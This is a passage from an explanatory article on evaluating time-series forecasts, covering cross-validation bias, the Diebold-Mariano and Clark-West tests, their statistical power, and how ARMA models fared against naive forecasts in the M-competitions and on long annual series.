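A short series may not have enough data for both a first training set and a useful test set. Ordinary cross-validation uses the data more fully. The analyst divides the observations at random into, say, five groups, fits the model to four and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until the model has predicted every group. The drawback is that the model often predicts a value with coefficients estimated partly from later values.

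Hewamalage and colleagues nevertheless consider this valid for purely autoregressive models of stationary series, if the model has enough lags to leave no autocorrelation in its errors. They rely on theoretical and simulation results that Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo published in 2018. Models with a moving-average term are harder to test this way, because the forecaster recovers each shock from the one before and the missing observations interrupt the sequence.

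Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that uncorrelated errors are not enough to prevent bias. The note, published in December 2025, considers the version that leaves out one observation at a time. Let μ(t) be the part of y(t) that the past determines and m(t) the fitted model's prediction. The squared error is then

(μ(t) − m(t))² + 2(μ(t) − m(t))·ε(t) + ε(t)²

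The first term measures how far the model is from the best possible forecast, and the last is the same for every model. Cross-validation therefore ranks models correctly on average if the middle term averages zero, as it does with independent data. In an AR(1), however, the shock ε(t) also affects y(t+1) and later values, which the analyst uses to estimate the coefficients that determine m(t). The prediction and the shock are then generally correlated, even when the shock is unpredictable from the past.

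This bias can differ between models, so it can change which one appears best. Lusompa notes that the bias disappears as the sample grows, and suggests that small samples instead use methods that leave out blocks of neighbouring observations. The note proves that the bias exists but doesn't estimate its size, so it doesn't show how often cross-validation would choose the wrong model.

In Lusompa's example, only the last observation is free of the bias, because all the data used to predict it come earlier. Forecasts from successive origins always use only earlier data, so they avoid the bias, but the earliest fits have less data.

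Leave-one-out cross-validation also understates the forecast error of the training mean. The average of the remaining data includes the neighbours on both sides of the gap, which resemble the missing value. For an AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and 100 observations, the expected MSE of the mean is 0.84V in leave-one-out cross-validation but 0.99V when it forecasts the next value. The baseline's RMSE is therefore about 8% too low, which is enough to hide the advantage of many fitted models.

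Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) compared cross-validation with tests that keep the data in time order. Hewamalage and colleagues report that the study found leaving out blocks worked best for stationary series, while keeping the time order was the right choice for non-stationary ones. They object that the study's models did not handle non-stationarity, and say cross-validation may still work if the analyst first makes the series stationary, for example by differencing it.

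## How can one tell a real advantage from luck?

In the six-value example, the AR(1)'s RMSE was 24% lower than the last value's and 1% lower than the training mean's. Even if two methods are equally accurate in the long run, one will almost always have a lower error in a particular sample. To judge whether an advantage is more than luck, analysts compare its average size with how much it varies from one forecast to the next.

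### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed the test that most forecasters now use. For each test date, the analyst subtracts the model's squared error from the baseline's. If e1 is the baseline's error and e2 the model's, the loss difference is

d(t) = e1(t)² − e2(t)²

A positive value means that the model was closer on that date. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero. For P one-step forecasts with an average difference of d̄, the statistic is

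DM = d̄ / √(γ(0)/P)

where γ(0) is the variance of the differences. If the null hypothesis is true and P is large, DM has approximately a standard normal distribution. A value beyond ±1.96 is then significant at the 5% level, or a value above 1.645 if the analyst tests only whether the model is better.

The test works with any penalty for errors, not just squared error. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses that it needs only one assumption, that the loss difference is stationary. Plotting this difference over time gives a rough check. If the mean of the forecasted series shifts halfway through the test period, the differences may change from mostly positive to mostly negative, so their average describes neither half.

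In the six-value example, the differences between the training mean and the AR(1) are 0.96, 0.12, 0.66, −1.53, −0.01 and −0.10. They average 0.0172 and have a standard deviation of 0.788, so DM = 0.0172/(0.788/√6) = 0.05. A 95% confidence interval for the expected difference is about −0.89 to 0.92, which is wide given that the training mean's MSE is only 0.70. Six forecasts therefore give almost no information about which method is better. Even the 24% lead over the last value has a p-value of about 0.20, so a gap at least that large would be unsurprising if the two forecasts were equally accurate.

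Forecasts more than one step ahead need a different variance. A twelve-month forecast made in January and another made in February both miss the shocks of the eleven months they have in common, so their errors tend to be similar. Successive loss differences are then correlated, and 100 of them contain less information than 100 independent ones. Diebold and Mariano therefore replace γ(0) with

γ(0) + 2·(γ(1) + γ(2) + ... + γ(h−1))

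where γ(j) is the covariance between differences j periods apart. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of the best possible h-step forecasts are uncorrelated beyond that lag.

In short test sets, the original test finds too many significant differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold published the standard correction in 1997. It multiplies DM by

√((P + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/P)/P)

and takes the critical value from the t-distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. With 20 forecasts, the factor is 0.97 for one-step forecasts and 0.82 for four-step forecasts, and the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.09. For one-step forecasts, the corrected statistic is the ordinary t-statistic for the average difference.

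The correction does not help if the estimated variance is negative, which can happen whenever h exceeds 1. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) simulated six-step forecasts and got a negative estimate about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes any difference significant in a two-sided test.

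At long horizons, the test can give too many false positives even when the variance is positive. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, simulated equally accurate forecasts and counted how often several versions of the test wrongly indicated a difference at the 5% level. With 75 forecasts twelve steps ahead, the original test gave a false positive in 16% of simulations and the corrected one in 11%. A version that uses more autocovariances, gives distant ones less weight and raises the critical value gave one in 5%.

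The conclusion can depend on which version of the test is used. Shin and Schor compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the no-change forecast of US output growth over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original statistic was 2.79 and the corrected one 2.76, both significant. The stricter version gave 2.26, below its critical value of about 2.64. When the versions disagree like this, Shin and Schor recommend relying on the stricter one.

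### How many forecasts a test needs

A correct ARMA model may have a real advantage that the test is unlikely to detect. Suppose that the analyst knows the true AR(1) and compares it with the last value, one step ahead. Let a be the proportion by which the last value's MSE exceeds the model's, which is (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). With normal shocks and a shock variance of one, the loss difference has a mean of a and a variance of 4a + 2a². The typical value of the statistic, its mean difference divided by the standard error, is therefore

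√(P/(4/a + 2))

For φ = 0.9, the expected test statistic is only 0.88 with 60 test points, or five years of monthly data. It reaches 1.645, the one-sided 5% critical value, at about 210 points, and even then the result would be significant only about half the time.

| φ | RMSE reduction against last value | Test points for a typical statistic of 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 38 |
| 0.8 | 5.1% | 103 |
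| 0.9 | 2.5% | 211 |
| 0.95 | 1.3% | 428 |
| 0.98 | 0.5% | 1,077 |

Halving a small advantage roughly doubles the number of forecasts needed. The table is also optimistic, because estimating the parameters would shrink or remove the advantage.

Shin and Schor's simulations show the same difficulty with another pair of simple forecasts. In one set, forecasting zero gave an MSE about 3% lower than forecasting the average of the latest 25 observations. After the critical values were adjusted so that every version of the test had the same false-positive rate, the chance of detecting a difference with 75 one-step forecasts was only 9 to 13%. With 1,000 forecasts, it was 75 to 81% for the main versions.

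An insignificant result therefore does not show that two forecasts are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two sets of neural networks with the last value on 966 trading days of the S&P 500 share index. Both sets had a slightly higher RMSE than the last value, but neither difference was significant (test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15). The paper rightly attributes this to a lack of power instead of concluding that the networks matched the last value.

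### Why nested models need a different test

The training mean and the last value are both special cases of an ARMA model, so they are nested in it. Nesting causes two problems for the Diebold-Mariano test.

When the baseline is a special case of the ARMA model, the variance of the loss differences can disappear in large samples. Suppose an AR(1) model is compared with the training mean on a series that is white noise around a constant, so the true φ is zero. As the training set grows, the estimated φ approaches zero and the AR(1) forecast approaches the mean. The loss differences then shrink towards zero, and so does their variance. Clark and McCracken (2010) explain in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* that the usual theory fails here because it requires a positive variance. The test statistic still has a distribution, but it isn't normal. A linear trend is not a special case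 of a stationary ARMA model, so a comparison with that baseline doesn't have this problem.

The other problem is that estimation error puts the larger model at a disadvantage when its extra parameters are truly zero. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, simulated an unpredictable series and compared a no-change forecast with a regression on an irrelevant variable. With 120 training observations and 144 forecasts, the no-change forecast had the lower MSE in 90.3% of the simulations. The analyst should therefore expect the baseline to have the lower MSE if the extra parameters are useless, but this may also happen if they are useful.

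Clark and West's remedy follows from a little algebra. Let f1 be the baseline's forecast and f2 the model's. The model's error is e2 = e1 − (f2 − f1), so

e1² − e2² = 2·e1·(f2 − f1) − (f2 − f1)²

If the baseline is the true model, nothing known in advance predicts its error, so the first term on the right averages about zero. The second term is never positive, and it measures the noise that pushes the difference below zero. Adding (f2 − f1)² back gives the adjusted difference,

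e1² − e2² + (f2 − f1)² = 2·e1·(f2 − f1)

The analyst then computes the ordinary t-statistic for the average adjusted difference. The test is one-sided, with critical values of 1.282 at the 10% level and 1.645 at the 5% level.

The test measures whether the model's forecast differs from the baseline's in the direction of the actual value. The right-hand side is positive on dates when it does, for example when the baseline was too low and the model's forecast was higher. The next table applies the adjustment to the AR(1) and the training mean in the six-value example.

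| Period | Error of mean | AR(1) forecast minus mean | Loss difference | Adjustment | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.90 | −1.53 | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.24 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.8 | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Average | | | 0.017 | 0.455 | 0.472 |

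Nearly all of the adjusted difference comes from the adjustment. The adjusted difference has a standard error of 0.436 and a t-statistic of 1.08, compared with 0.05 before the adjustment. The new t-statistic is still below the critical value of 1.282, and most of the average adjusted difference comes from the first period.

Clark and West (2006) later extended the method to other baselines in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* and checked it in 48 sets of simulations, with data resembling stock returns or GDP growth. A test at the 10% level should reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. The median rejection rate was 8.0% with the adjustment and 0.8% without it. In a simulation with 120 training observations and 360 forecasts, the larger model would have had a 5% lower MSE if its parameters had been known. The adjusted test detected this improvement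 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the unadjusted test.

Some ARMA comparisons fall outside the theory behind these critical values. Clark and West assume linear models fitted by least squares and warn that some of their results may not extend to nonlinear models, which include those with a moving-average term. Another is the comparison of the last value with an AR(1) for the level of the series, because the AR(1)'s predictor, y(t−1), is a random walk under the null hypothesis. Clark and McCracken listed nested models for such data as a topic for future research.

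Simulation can provide critical values in such cases. The analyst generates many series from the baseline model, repeats the whole fitting and forecasting procedure on each, and counts how often the resulting statistic is at least as large as the one from the real data. This works well if the baseline model describes the data correctly apart from the extra terms.

Other tests avoid the vanishing variance. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) builds on two 2023 papers by Pitarakis, whose test statistics are normally distributed even for nested models. One approach averages each model's errors over stretches of the test set that do not fully overlap, so the difference between the averages keeps some variance even when the forecasts are identical.

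### Useful information is not the same as better forecasts

A significant Clark-West result shows that the larger model contains information that the baseline lacks. It does not show that the model's forecasts are more accurate. The distinction is easiest to see by mixing the two forecasts, with weight w on the model and 1 − w on the baseline. The weight that minimizes the MSE of the mixture is

w* = average of e1·(e1 − e2) / average of (e1 − e2)²

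Since e1 − e2 equals f2 − f1, the numerator is half the average adjusted difference. The Clark-West statistic is therefore positive whenever w* is above zero, meaning that giving the model a little weight would have improved on the baseline. The MSE of the mixture is symmetric around w*, so the model alone beats the baseline alone only if w* is above one half. In the six-value example, w* is 0.52, so the model's lead over the mean is tiny.

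The Clark-West test needs fewer forecasts to detect an advantage because it has the weaker requirement. When the known AR(1) with φ = 0.9 is compared with the last-value forecast over 60 test points, the typical Clark-West statistic is 1.69, while the typical Diebold-Mariano statistic is 0.88.

The two criteria disagree in an example from Clark and West. They forecast US GDP growth for the 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004, using an AR(1) as the baseline and a larger model that added an index of economic activity. With a rolling window, the larger model had the higher MSE, 3.93 against 3.89. The adjustment was about a quarter of the larger model's MSE, and the adjusted t-statistic was 2.07, which is significant at the 5% level. The implied w* is about 0.48. A forecaster who had to choose one of the two models would have done slightly better with the AR(1), although the index contained useful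 information.

The gap is wider in Gogas's simulated unemployment data, where the last value beat a model based on gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The Diebold-Mariano test gave p = 0.054 in favour of the last value, while the Clark-West test gave p = 0.032 in favour of the model.

Gogas concludes that the model's predictors contained some information beyond the last value, but not enough to make its forecasts more accurate. In the mixture, this means w* was between zero and one half. The model predicted unemployment from five other series, so the last value was not a special case of it. The Clark-West result is therefore better understood as evidence that combining the two forecasts might help than as a correction for unneeded parameters. Reporting only the p-value of 0.032 would give the impression that the model was more accurate, although its RMSE was 22% higher.

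### Testing the forecasts as the analyst actually makes them

The Clark-West null hypothesis concerns the true parameters, which no forecaster knows. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, instead test whether the two forecasting methods are equally accurate with their estimated parameters, so their null hypothesis includes estimation error.

For example, with φ = 0.1 and a rolling window of 100 observations, using φ lowers the expected MSE by about as much as the error in estimating φ raises it, so the AR(1) forecasts about as well as the mean of the window. The Clark-West null hypothesis is false here because φ is not zero, even though neither method forecasts better and Giacomini and White's null hypothesis is therefore true.

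For average accuracy, Giacomini and White's statistic is the same as Diebold and Mariano's. It is valid for nested models because of the rolling window. If the window stays at 100 observations, the estimates keep varying however long the test lasts, so the two forecasts never become identical. Clark and McCracken note that the theory does not cover expanding windows and that it treats the window as short relative to the number of forecasts. Refitting to 80 months and testing on 20 would fit this assumption poorly.

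Giacomini and White also propose a conditional test, which checks whether current information predicts the loss difference. For instance, an AR(1) might beat the last value mainly when the series is far from its mean. Giacomini and White turn this into a decision rule that uses the latest information to choose the forecast for a particular future date.

*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the null hypothesis of the conditional version cannot be true when the analyst estimates the parameters with a rolling window, and that for many kinds of series it is false even without estimation. For example, an AR(1) forecast with known parameters has an expected advantage over the mean of φ²(y(T) − μ)², which is zero when the series is at its mean and grows as the series moves away. Two different forecasts would have equal expected accuracy on every date only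 by an unlikely coincidence. The objection does not rule out equal accuracy on average over all dates, which is usually the question when comparing a forecast with a baseline.

### Corrections for trying many models

A p-value is misleading if the analyst reports only the best of many comparisons. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 models needs a p-value of 0.25% or less. For a known AR(1) with φ = 0.9, this raises the number of test points needed for a typical test statistic to reach the threshold from 211 to about 615.

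Holm's correction is somewhat less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on. Gogas's software applies it when comparing the selected model with the other models and the baseline. In the unemployment example, it raised the p-value for the comparison with the last value from 0.054 to 0.378.

These corrections do not account for the fact that models fitted to the same data often make similar forecasts. White's test, published in 2000, uses resampling to estimate how large the best model's advantage would typically be if none of the models truly beat the baseline. Clark and McCracken note that a 2005 version by Peter Hansen has more power and is less affected by adding very poor models to the set. Both tests are for models that do not nest the baseline. For a small set of nested models, such as several ARMA models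 compared with the training mean, Hubrich and West compare the largest adjusted t-statistic with the simulated maximum of several normal variables.

All these corrections require counting every specification the analyst tried. If the analyst rejected 30 specifications before arriving at the five in the final table, a correction for five comparisons is too weak.

### Does comparing models require a test set?

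Diebold and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts, which may come from surveys, markets or experts and need not involve any known model. Researchers then adopted it to compare models they had fitted themselves. Diebold has objected to this use, arguing that it is usually better to compare models on the whole sample, because setting aside a test period discards data.

Testing forecasts on only the last part of a sample can lose a lot of information. Suppose an analyst has 100 observations of an AR(1) with φ = 0.2. A test of whether φ is zero typically gives a t-statistic of about 2.0 on the full sample. If the analyst instead compares the model's forecasts with the mean on the last 20 observations, the typical Diebold-Mariano statistic is only 0.45, even if the parameters are known.

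Full-sample methods guard against overfitting by penalizing extra parameters. For normal regressions, the AIC selects the model with the lowest value of e^(2k/T)·MSE, where k is the number of parameters and the MSE comes from fitting all T observations. The Schwarz criterion, or BIC, uses the harsher penalty T^(k/T). With 100 observations, an extra parameter must lower the fitted MSE by 2.0% to improve the AIC and by 4.5% to improve the Schwarz criterion. Choosing the model with the lowest test error can find the true model in very large samples, but Diebold notes that the Schwarz criterion has the same property, is easier to compute and uses all the data.

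Diebold still sees a use for test-set comparisons in studying when a model did well, such as in recessions but not in expansions.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, reply that a spurious winner is harder to find on a test set than on the training data. They simulated 50 observations of an unpredictable series and searched for the best regression on useless predictors. A single regression with four predictors had a 5% chance of exceeding their threshold on the training data. To reach the same chance on new data, they had to search 4,845 such regressions, every choice of four predictors from 20. Estimation error makes the larger model's forecasts worse on new data, so an unneeded model is unlikely to win by much.

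This protection depends on leaving the larger model's disadvantage in place. Hansen and Timmermann point out that the Clark-West adjustment removes that disadvantage, which weakens the case for using a test set to guard against searching. They also found that searching over the date that separates the training data from the test data can raise the false positive rate from 5% to more than 20%. They recommend reporting both full-sample and test-set results.

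Clark and McCracken think the strongest argument for a test set is that it can reveal changes over time. A full-sample test might find a clear autocorrelation that existed only in the first half of the data, but forecasts for the second half would show that the model had stopped working. One example is an ARMA model that forecasts worse than the last value after the mean shifts.

The full sample gives a stronger test of whether a series has autocorrelation that an ARMA model could use. But the analyst needs forecasts made without later data to show that the procedure, including its estimation errors and its response to change, would have forecast better than the last value.

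### Choosing which forecast to use next

Choosing a model to forecast next month is a different problem from establishing that one model is better. In a 2003 draft of their paper, Giacomini and White argued that the usual tests are not necessarily useful for choosing a model. Costantini and Kunst examined whether requiring a significant result improves later forecasts.

One study compared one-step forecasts from an AR(1) and an ARMA(1,1) on the second half of each ARMA(1,1) series of 50 or 100 observations. One rule selected the model with the lower MSE. A stricter rule selected the ARMA(1,1) only if its MSE was significantly lower at the 5% level. The study then compared how well the model chosen by each rule forecast the next observation.

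Requiring a significant Diebold-Mariano test before choosing the model with a moving-average term made the later forecasts worse over much of the range of φ and θ. The test used normal critical values, which are wrong for nested models. The requirement helped only in part of the region where the AR(1) forecasts better anyway. Giacomini and White's test had the same weakness. Both rules still selected the AR(1) when the moving-average term was large enough to be worth estimating.

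Simulated critical values improved the Diebold-Mariano rule, especially in the shorter series, but the AIC did about as well with much less computation. Costantini and Kunst found that both the AIC and the lower-MSE rule behave roughly like tests at a 20% level. A 5% level makes sense when a false claim is much worse than a missed discovery. When the only aim is an accurate forecast, wrongly keeping the simple model can do as much harm as wrongly choosing the larger one.

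The result does not hold for every kind of series. When the true model was an ARMA(2,2) and the candidates were an AR(2) and an ARMA(1,1), neither of which nests the other, adding the Diebold-Mariano test to the lower-MSE rule often helped with 100 observations, and the combination did about as well as the AIC. Using critical values simulated from the AR(2) gave much worse results, partly because the AR(2) was usually the wrong model.

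On a nonlinear series modelled on US output growth, the AIC was one of the weaker rules. With 100 observations, the test requirement cut the number of times the larger model was selected from 303 in 1,000 to 58, but the MSE of the later forecasts fell by only about 0.1%. Selection with and without the requirement led to different forecasts in roughly 245 cases, and each was better in about half of them.

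## How have ARMA models done against simple forecasts on real series?

In the forecasting competitions of the 1980s and early 1990s, ARMA models did slightly worse on average than a forecast that repeated the latest seasonally adjusted value. Automatic versions later beat that baseline by around 10%. On long annual series, the best forecast depends mainly on how persistent the series is.

### ARIMA models as the simple rival

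In the early 1970s, ARIMA models were the simple benchmark for large econometric models, which forecast the economy with systems of equations. In 1972, Charles Nelson tested one of these large models in *The prediction performance of the FRB–MIT–PENN model of the US economy*. *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1997) lists Nelson's article among five studies from 1972 to 1975 in which ARIMA models could outperform large econometric models. Because ARIMA models used only the past values of the series they forecast, these results made the Box-Jenkins method of choosing and fitting them very popular among academics.

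An ARIMA model that forecasts better than a large econometric model may still forecast worse than the last value, because the econometric model might be less accurate than both. Studies that compared ARIMA models directly with simple methods had conflicting results. Newbold and Granger found in 1974 that Box-Jenkins forecasts were more accurate than exponential smoothing. Makridakis and Hibon found in 1979, on 111 series, that simple methods were at least as accurate. Critics of the 1979 study suggested several changes, and in the next study experts ran the methods, rather than one person running them all.

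### The first M-competition

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the competition that followed. It had 1,001 series from firms, industries and countries, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. Seven experts ran 24 methods and forecast six years, eight quarters or 18 months ahead from a single origin in each series.

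The Box-Jenkins method took more than an hour per series because the analyst had to examine the autocorrelations, choose a model and check its errors. Allan Andersen therefore applied it to only 111 of the series, taking every ninth one starting with the fourth.

The competition included two versions of the last-value forecast. Naive 1 repeats the last value. Naive 2 removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last adjusted value, and then puts the pattern back. Suppose a shop's sales are normally 20% above average in December and 10% below average in January. If December sales are 120, the adjusted value is 100 and the forecast for January is 90. The seasonal naive forecast would instead repeat last January's sales.

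Naive 2 had a lower mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) than Box-Jenkins, and simple exponential smoothing of the adjusted data had a lower one still. MAPE is the average size of the errors, each expressed as a percentage of the actual value. Makridakis and Hibon report the same ranking for the 1979 study and for a second competition published in 1993.

Average ranks show how close the methods were. The table compares Box-Jenkins with exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data, with all 24 methods ranked on each series. A positive number means Box-Jenkins ranked higher.

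| Series | Box-Jenkins's lead in average rank | Lead needed for significance at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| All 111 | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| Yearly | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Quarterly | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| Monthly | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Seasonal | −0.07 | 0.42 |
| Non-seasonal | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Firms and their products | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| National economies | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Over all 111 series, the gap between Box-Jenkins and simple exponential smoothing is less than a tenth of a rank. Box-Jenkins came closest to a significant lead on the yearly series, but probably more because of trends than autocorrelation. Many yearly series grow, and simple exponential smoothing forecasts a flat line. Holt's method, which adds a trend to exponential smoothing, had a significant lead of 2.22 ranks on the same series. On MAPE, Box-Jenkins only matched simple exponential smoothing for yearly data, and Makridakis and colleagues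 suggested that Box-Jenkins might have extended the trends too far.

### The dispute over the results

*Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) contains seven outside commentaries, along with replies from seven of the competition's nine authors. One commentator, Everette Gardner, saw no important advantage for Box-Jenkins anywhere in the results.

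Robert McLaughlin, a forecasting practitioner, asked how much of the change in each series the methods had predicted. On the 68 monthly series in Andersen's sample, the last value had a MAPE of 20.0% for forecasts up to a year ahead. The best of the 15 methods in his table predicted 38% of the change, so its MAPE was about 12.4%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the seasonal pattern, since only six of the 15 methods beat Naive 2. McLaughlin thought that any model unable to beat the last value should be disqualified. Milton Friedman had similarly argued in 1949 that an econometric model that does no better than a no-change forecast has captured none of the forces that cause change.

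Paul Newbold objected that most of the methods had run without human judgment. He also asked why an ARIMA model should lose badly to exponential smoothing, which is itself an ARIMA model that the analyst could have chosen. In his 1974 study with Granger, the cause had often been outliers, which can lead the analyst to the wrong model. For example, one large recording error in a random walk raises one change and lowers the next by the same amount. If the error is large enough, the estimated ρ(1) of the changes approaches −0.5, even though the true changes are independent. The analyst would then add a strong moving-average term that the series does not need.

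Andersen's reply shows how this could have happened. The software for choosing a model produced no plots, so Andersen saw a graph of each series only after choosing a tentative model. Andersen also noted that the result depended on the error measure. Box-Jenkins and the other complex methods were slightly better for short-term forecasts of the quarterly and monthly series when measured by the geometric mean of the squared one-step errors, which Newbold and Granger had used. At longer horizons the choice of method made little difference.

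David Pack, a Box-Jenkins forecaster, criticized the use of a single forecast origin. Pack used Box and Jenkins's published model of monthly airline passengers to make forecasts from seven successive months. Depending on the origin, the average MSE ranged from 83 to 196 over the first 12 months ahead and from 101 to 497 over months 13 to 24, in the units of Pack's table. A comparison on one such series could therefore give a very different result if it started a month later.

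To answer this criticism, Robert Carbone and Andersen re-ran two of the methods on the 111 series. They kept the coefficients fixed and moved the forecast origin through the test period, which gave 1,528 one-step forecasts for each method instead of 111. The table shows the MAPE for Box-Jenkins and for Automatic AEP, a method that needs no analyst.

| Method | One origin per series | All origins |
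|---|---|---|
| Box-Jenkins | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| Automatic AEP | 9.8% | 10.2% |

The order of the two methods reversed between the two designs. Box-Jenkins had a MAPE 5% higher than the other method's with one origin and 4% lower with all origins. Its median error was 5.3% against 4.6% with one origin and 5.2% against 5.4% with all origins. Carbone called the differences between the designs minor, and each method's MAPE did change by only half a percentage point or less. But the methods were so close that one forecast for each of the 111 series was not enough to rank them.

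### Which step of the Box-Jenkins method did the damage?

Makridakis and Hibon returned to the competition data in 1997 to find out why Box-Jenkins had done poorly. They first showed that an automatic program's forecasts were about as accurate as Andersen's on the 111 series, so they could use the program on all 1,001 series and change one step of the procedure at a time.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the MAPE |
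|---|---|
| Remove the seasonal pattern before fitting | Slightly lower throughout, but not significantly |
| Take logarithms or powers where needed | Slightly lower, significantly so only at 18 months |
| Subtract a straight line instead of differencing | Slightly higher at short horizons, slightly lower at long ones |
| Damp the trend instead of differencing | Consistently lower |
| Always use an AR(1), AR(2) or ARMA(1,1) | As low as with the selected model, or lower |
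| Always use an MA(1) or MA(2) | Higher at short horizons, lower at long ones |

Makridakis and Hibon concluded that the main problem was how the mean was made stationary. Box and Jenkins recommended differencing, which can make the forecast extend recent growth indefinitely. A damped trend instead adds a little less growth at each step. If a series has been rising by 2 a month, an undamped trend adds 36 over the next 18 months. A damped trend in which each month's growth is 0.8 times the previous month's adds 1.6, then 1.28, and so on, for a total of 7.9. The undamped forecast is better if the growth continues, but Makridakis and Hibon observe that few trends last.

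They tried four kinds of damping. Two came from exponential smoothing, one of which kept the forecast flat. The other two used an estimated AR(1) coefficient to shrink either a fitted line or the latest change. All four consistently beat differencing and nearly always beat the straight line. When an ARMA model used the same trend as one of the better simple methods, it was slightly more accurate than that method. Modelling the autocorrelation that remained around the trend therefore helped a little, but most of the improvement over the original Box-Jenkins forecasts came from handling the trend differently.

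The success of the fixed AR(1), AR(2) and ARMA(1,1) models fits the theory of estimation error, since choosing a small model in advance avoids the error added by searching for p and q. Makridakis and Hibon concluded that accurate forecasts require neither a close study of the autocorrelations nor a model whose errors pass a test for randomness. They did not explain why the pure moving-average models did worse at short horizons. A likely reason is that an MA(1) uses the latest shock to forecast only one step ahead and an MA(2) only two, so both discard information about longer-lasting deviations.

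These gains may be overstated. Makridakis and Hibon compared the variants on the same test data that had shown Box-Jenkins to be weak, and forecasters had been studying those data for 15 years, so some of the variants may suit these series better than new ones. This objection applies least to the finding about damping, because four different versions gave the same result.

### Automatic ARIMA in later competitions

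Automatic ARIMA programs have since beaten Naive 2 in larger competitions. The M3 competition, published in 2000, had 3,003 series and measured error with a symmetric version of the MAPE, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. An automatic Box-Jenkins program had an average error of 14.0%, which was 9% lower than Naive 2's 15.5%. The Theta method did better than both, at 13.0%. It is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing plus half the slope of a fitted line, so it also extends the trend cautiously.

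The M4 competition of 2018 had 100,000 series. Its main score divided a method's error by that of Naive 2 on two error measures and averaged the ratios, so Naive 2 scored 1 and lower was better. An automatic ARIMA program scored about 0.90, clearly better than Naive 2 but the same as the much simpler Theta method. The last value without seasonal adjustment scored 1.06. The winner, which combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, scored 0.82. Both the series and the software had changed since 1982, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from better programs.

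Researchers now compare ARIMA models with large models pretrained on many other series. The benchmark fev-bench (2025) has 100 forecasting tasks and uses the seasonal naive forecast as its baseline. The last-value forecast did 16.7% worse than this baseline on MASE, a gap similar to the one in Haugland and colleagues' mostly industrial data. AutoARIMA, which selects model orders automatically, beat the baseline, but the leading pretrained models beat AutoARIMA. Part of their lead may come from the additional variables supplied in nearly half of the tasks, which some pretrained models can use.

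### One hundred and fifty years of annual data

The competitions mix many kinds of series, which makes it hard to see when an ARMA model helps. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, separated series by persistence. They compared the sample mean, an AR(1), the last value and three models based on slow cycles in the data. Their 136 annual series cover 10 economic variables in 7 to 18 countries, and most run from the 1870s to 2020.

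Lunsford and West first fitted the models to 48 years of data, which for GDP growth meant 1871–1918. They forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, such as average growth over 1919–1928, rather than the value in the final year. They then moved the forecast origin forward one year at a time, using both an expanding and a rolling window.

They sorted the variables into two groups. The less persistent group had 92 series: growth in GDP, productivity, money and population, as well as inflation and share returns. The highly persistent group had 44: short- and long-term interest rates, real exchange rates and the share of investment in GDP.

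The table shows the median RMSE relative to the sample mean's, taken from Lunsford and West's (2024) *Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. It also shows how often the outcome fell inside each model's 68% forecast interval. Accurate intervals would contain the outcome 68% of the time.

| Series | Years ahead | RMSE: AR(1) | RMSE: last value | Coverage: mean | Coverage: AR(1) | Coverage: last value |
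|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less persistent | 10 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| Less persistent | 25 | 1.01 | 2.68 | 42% | 66% | 98% |
| Less persistent | 50 | 1.02 | 3.36 | 27% | 54% | 100% |
| Highly persistent | 10 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 13% | 55% | 70% |
| Highly persistent | 25 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 9% | 40% | 72% |
| Highly persistent | 50 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 4% | 31% | 78% |

For the less persistent series, the AR(1) tied with the mean, and the last value had at least twice their RMSE. We would expect similar results in theory. The median estimate of φ for GDP growth was 0.24. If growth followed an AR(1) with that coefficient, forecasting a ten-year average with the true AR(1) would give an RMSE only 0.3% below that of the true mean, because this year's growth has almost no bearing on most of the next ten years. The last value would have an RMSE about 2.7 times that of the mean, because any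 unusual growth in one year would be carried into the forecast for the whole decade.

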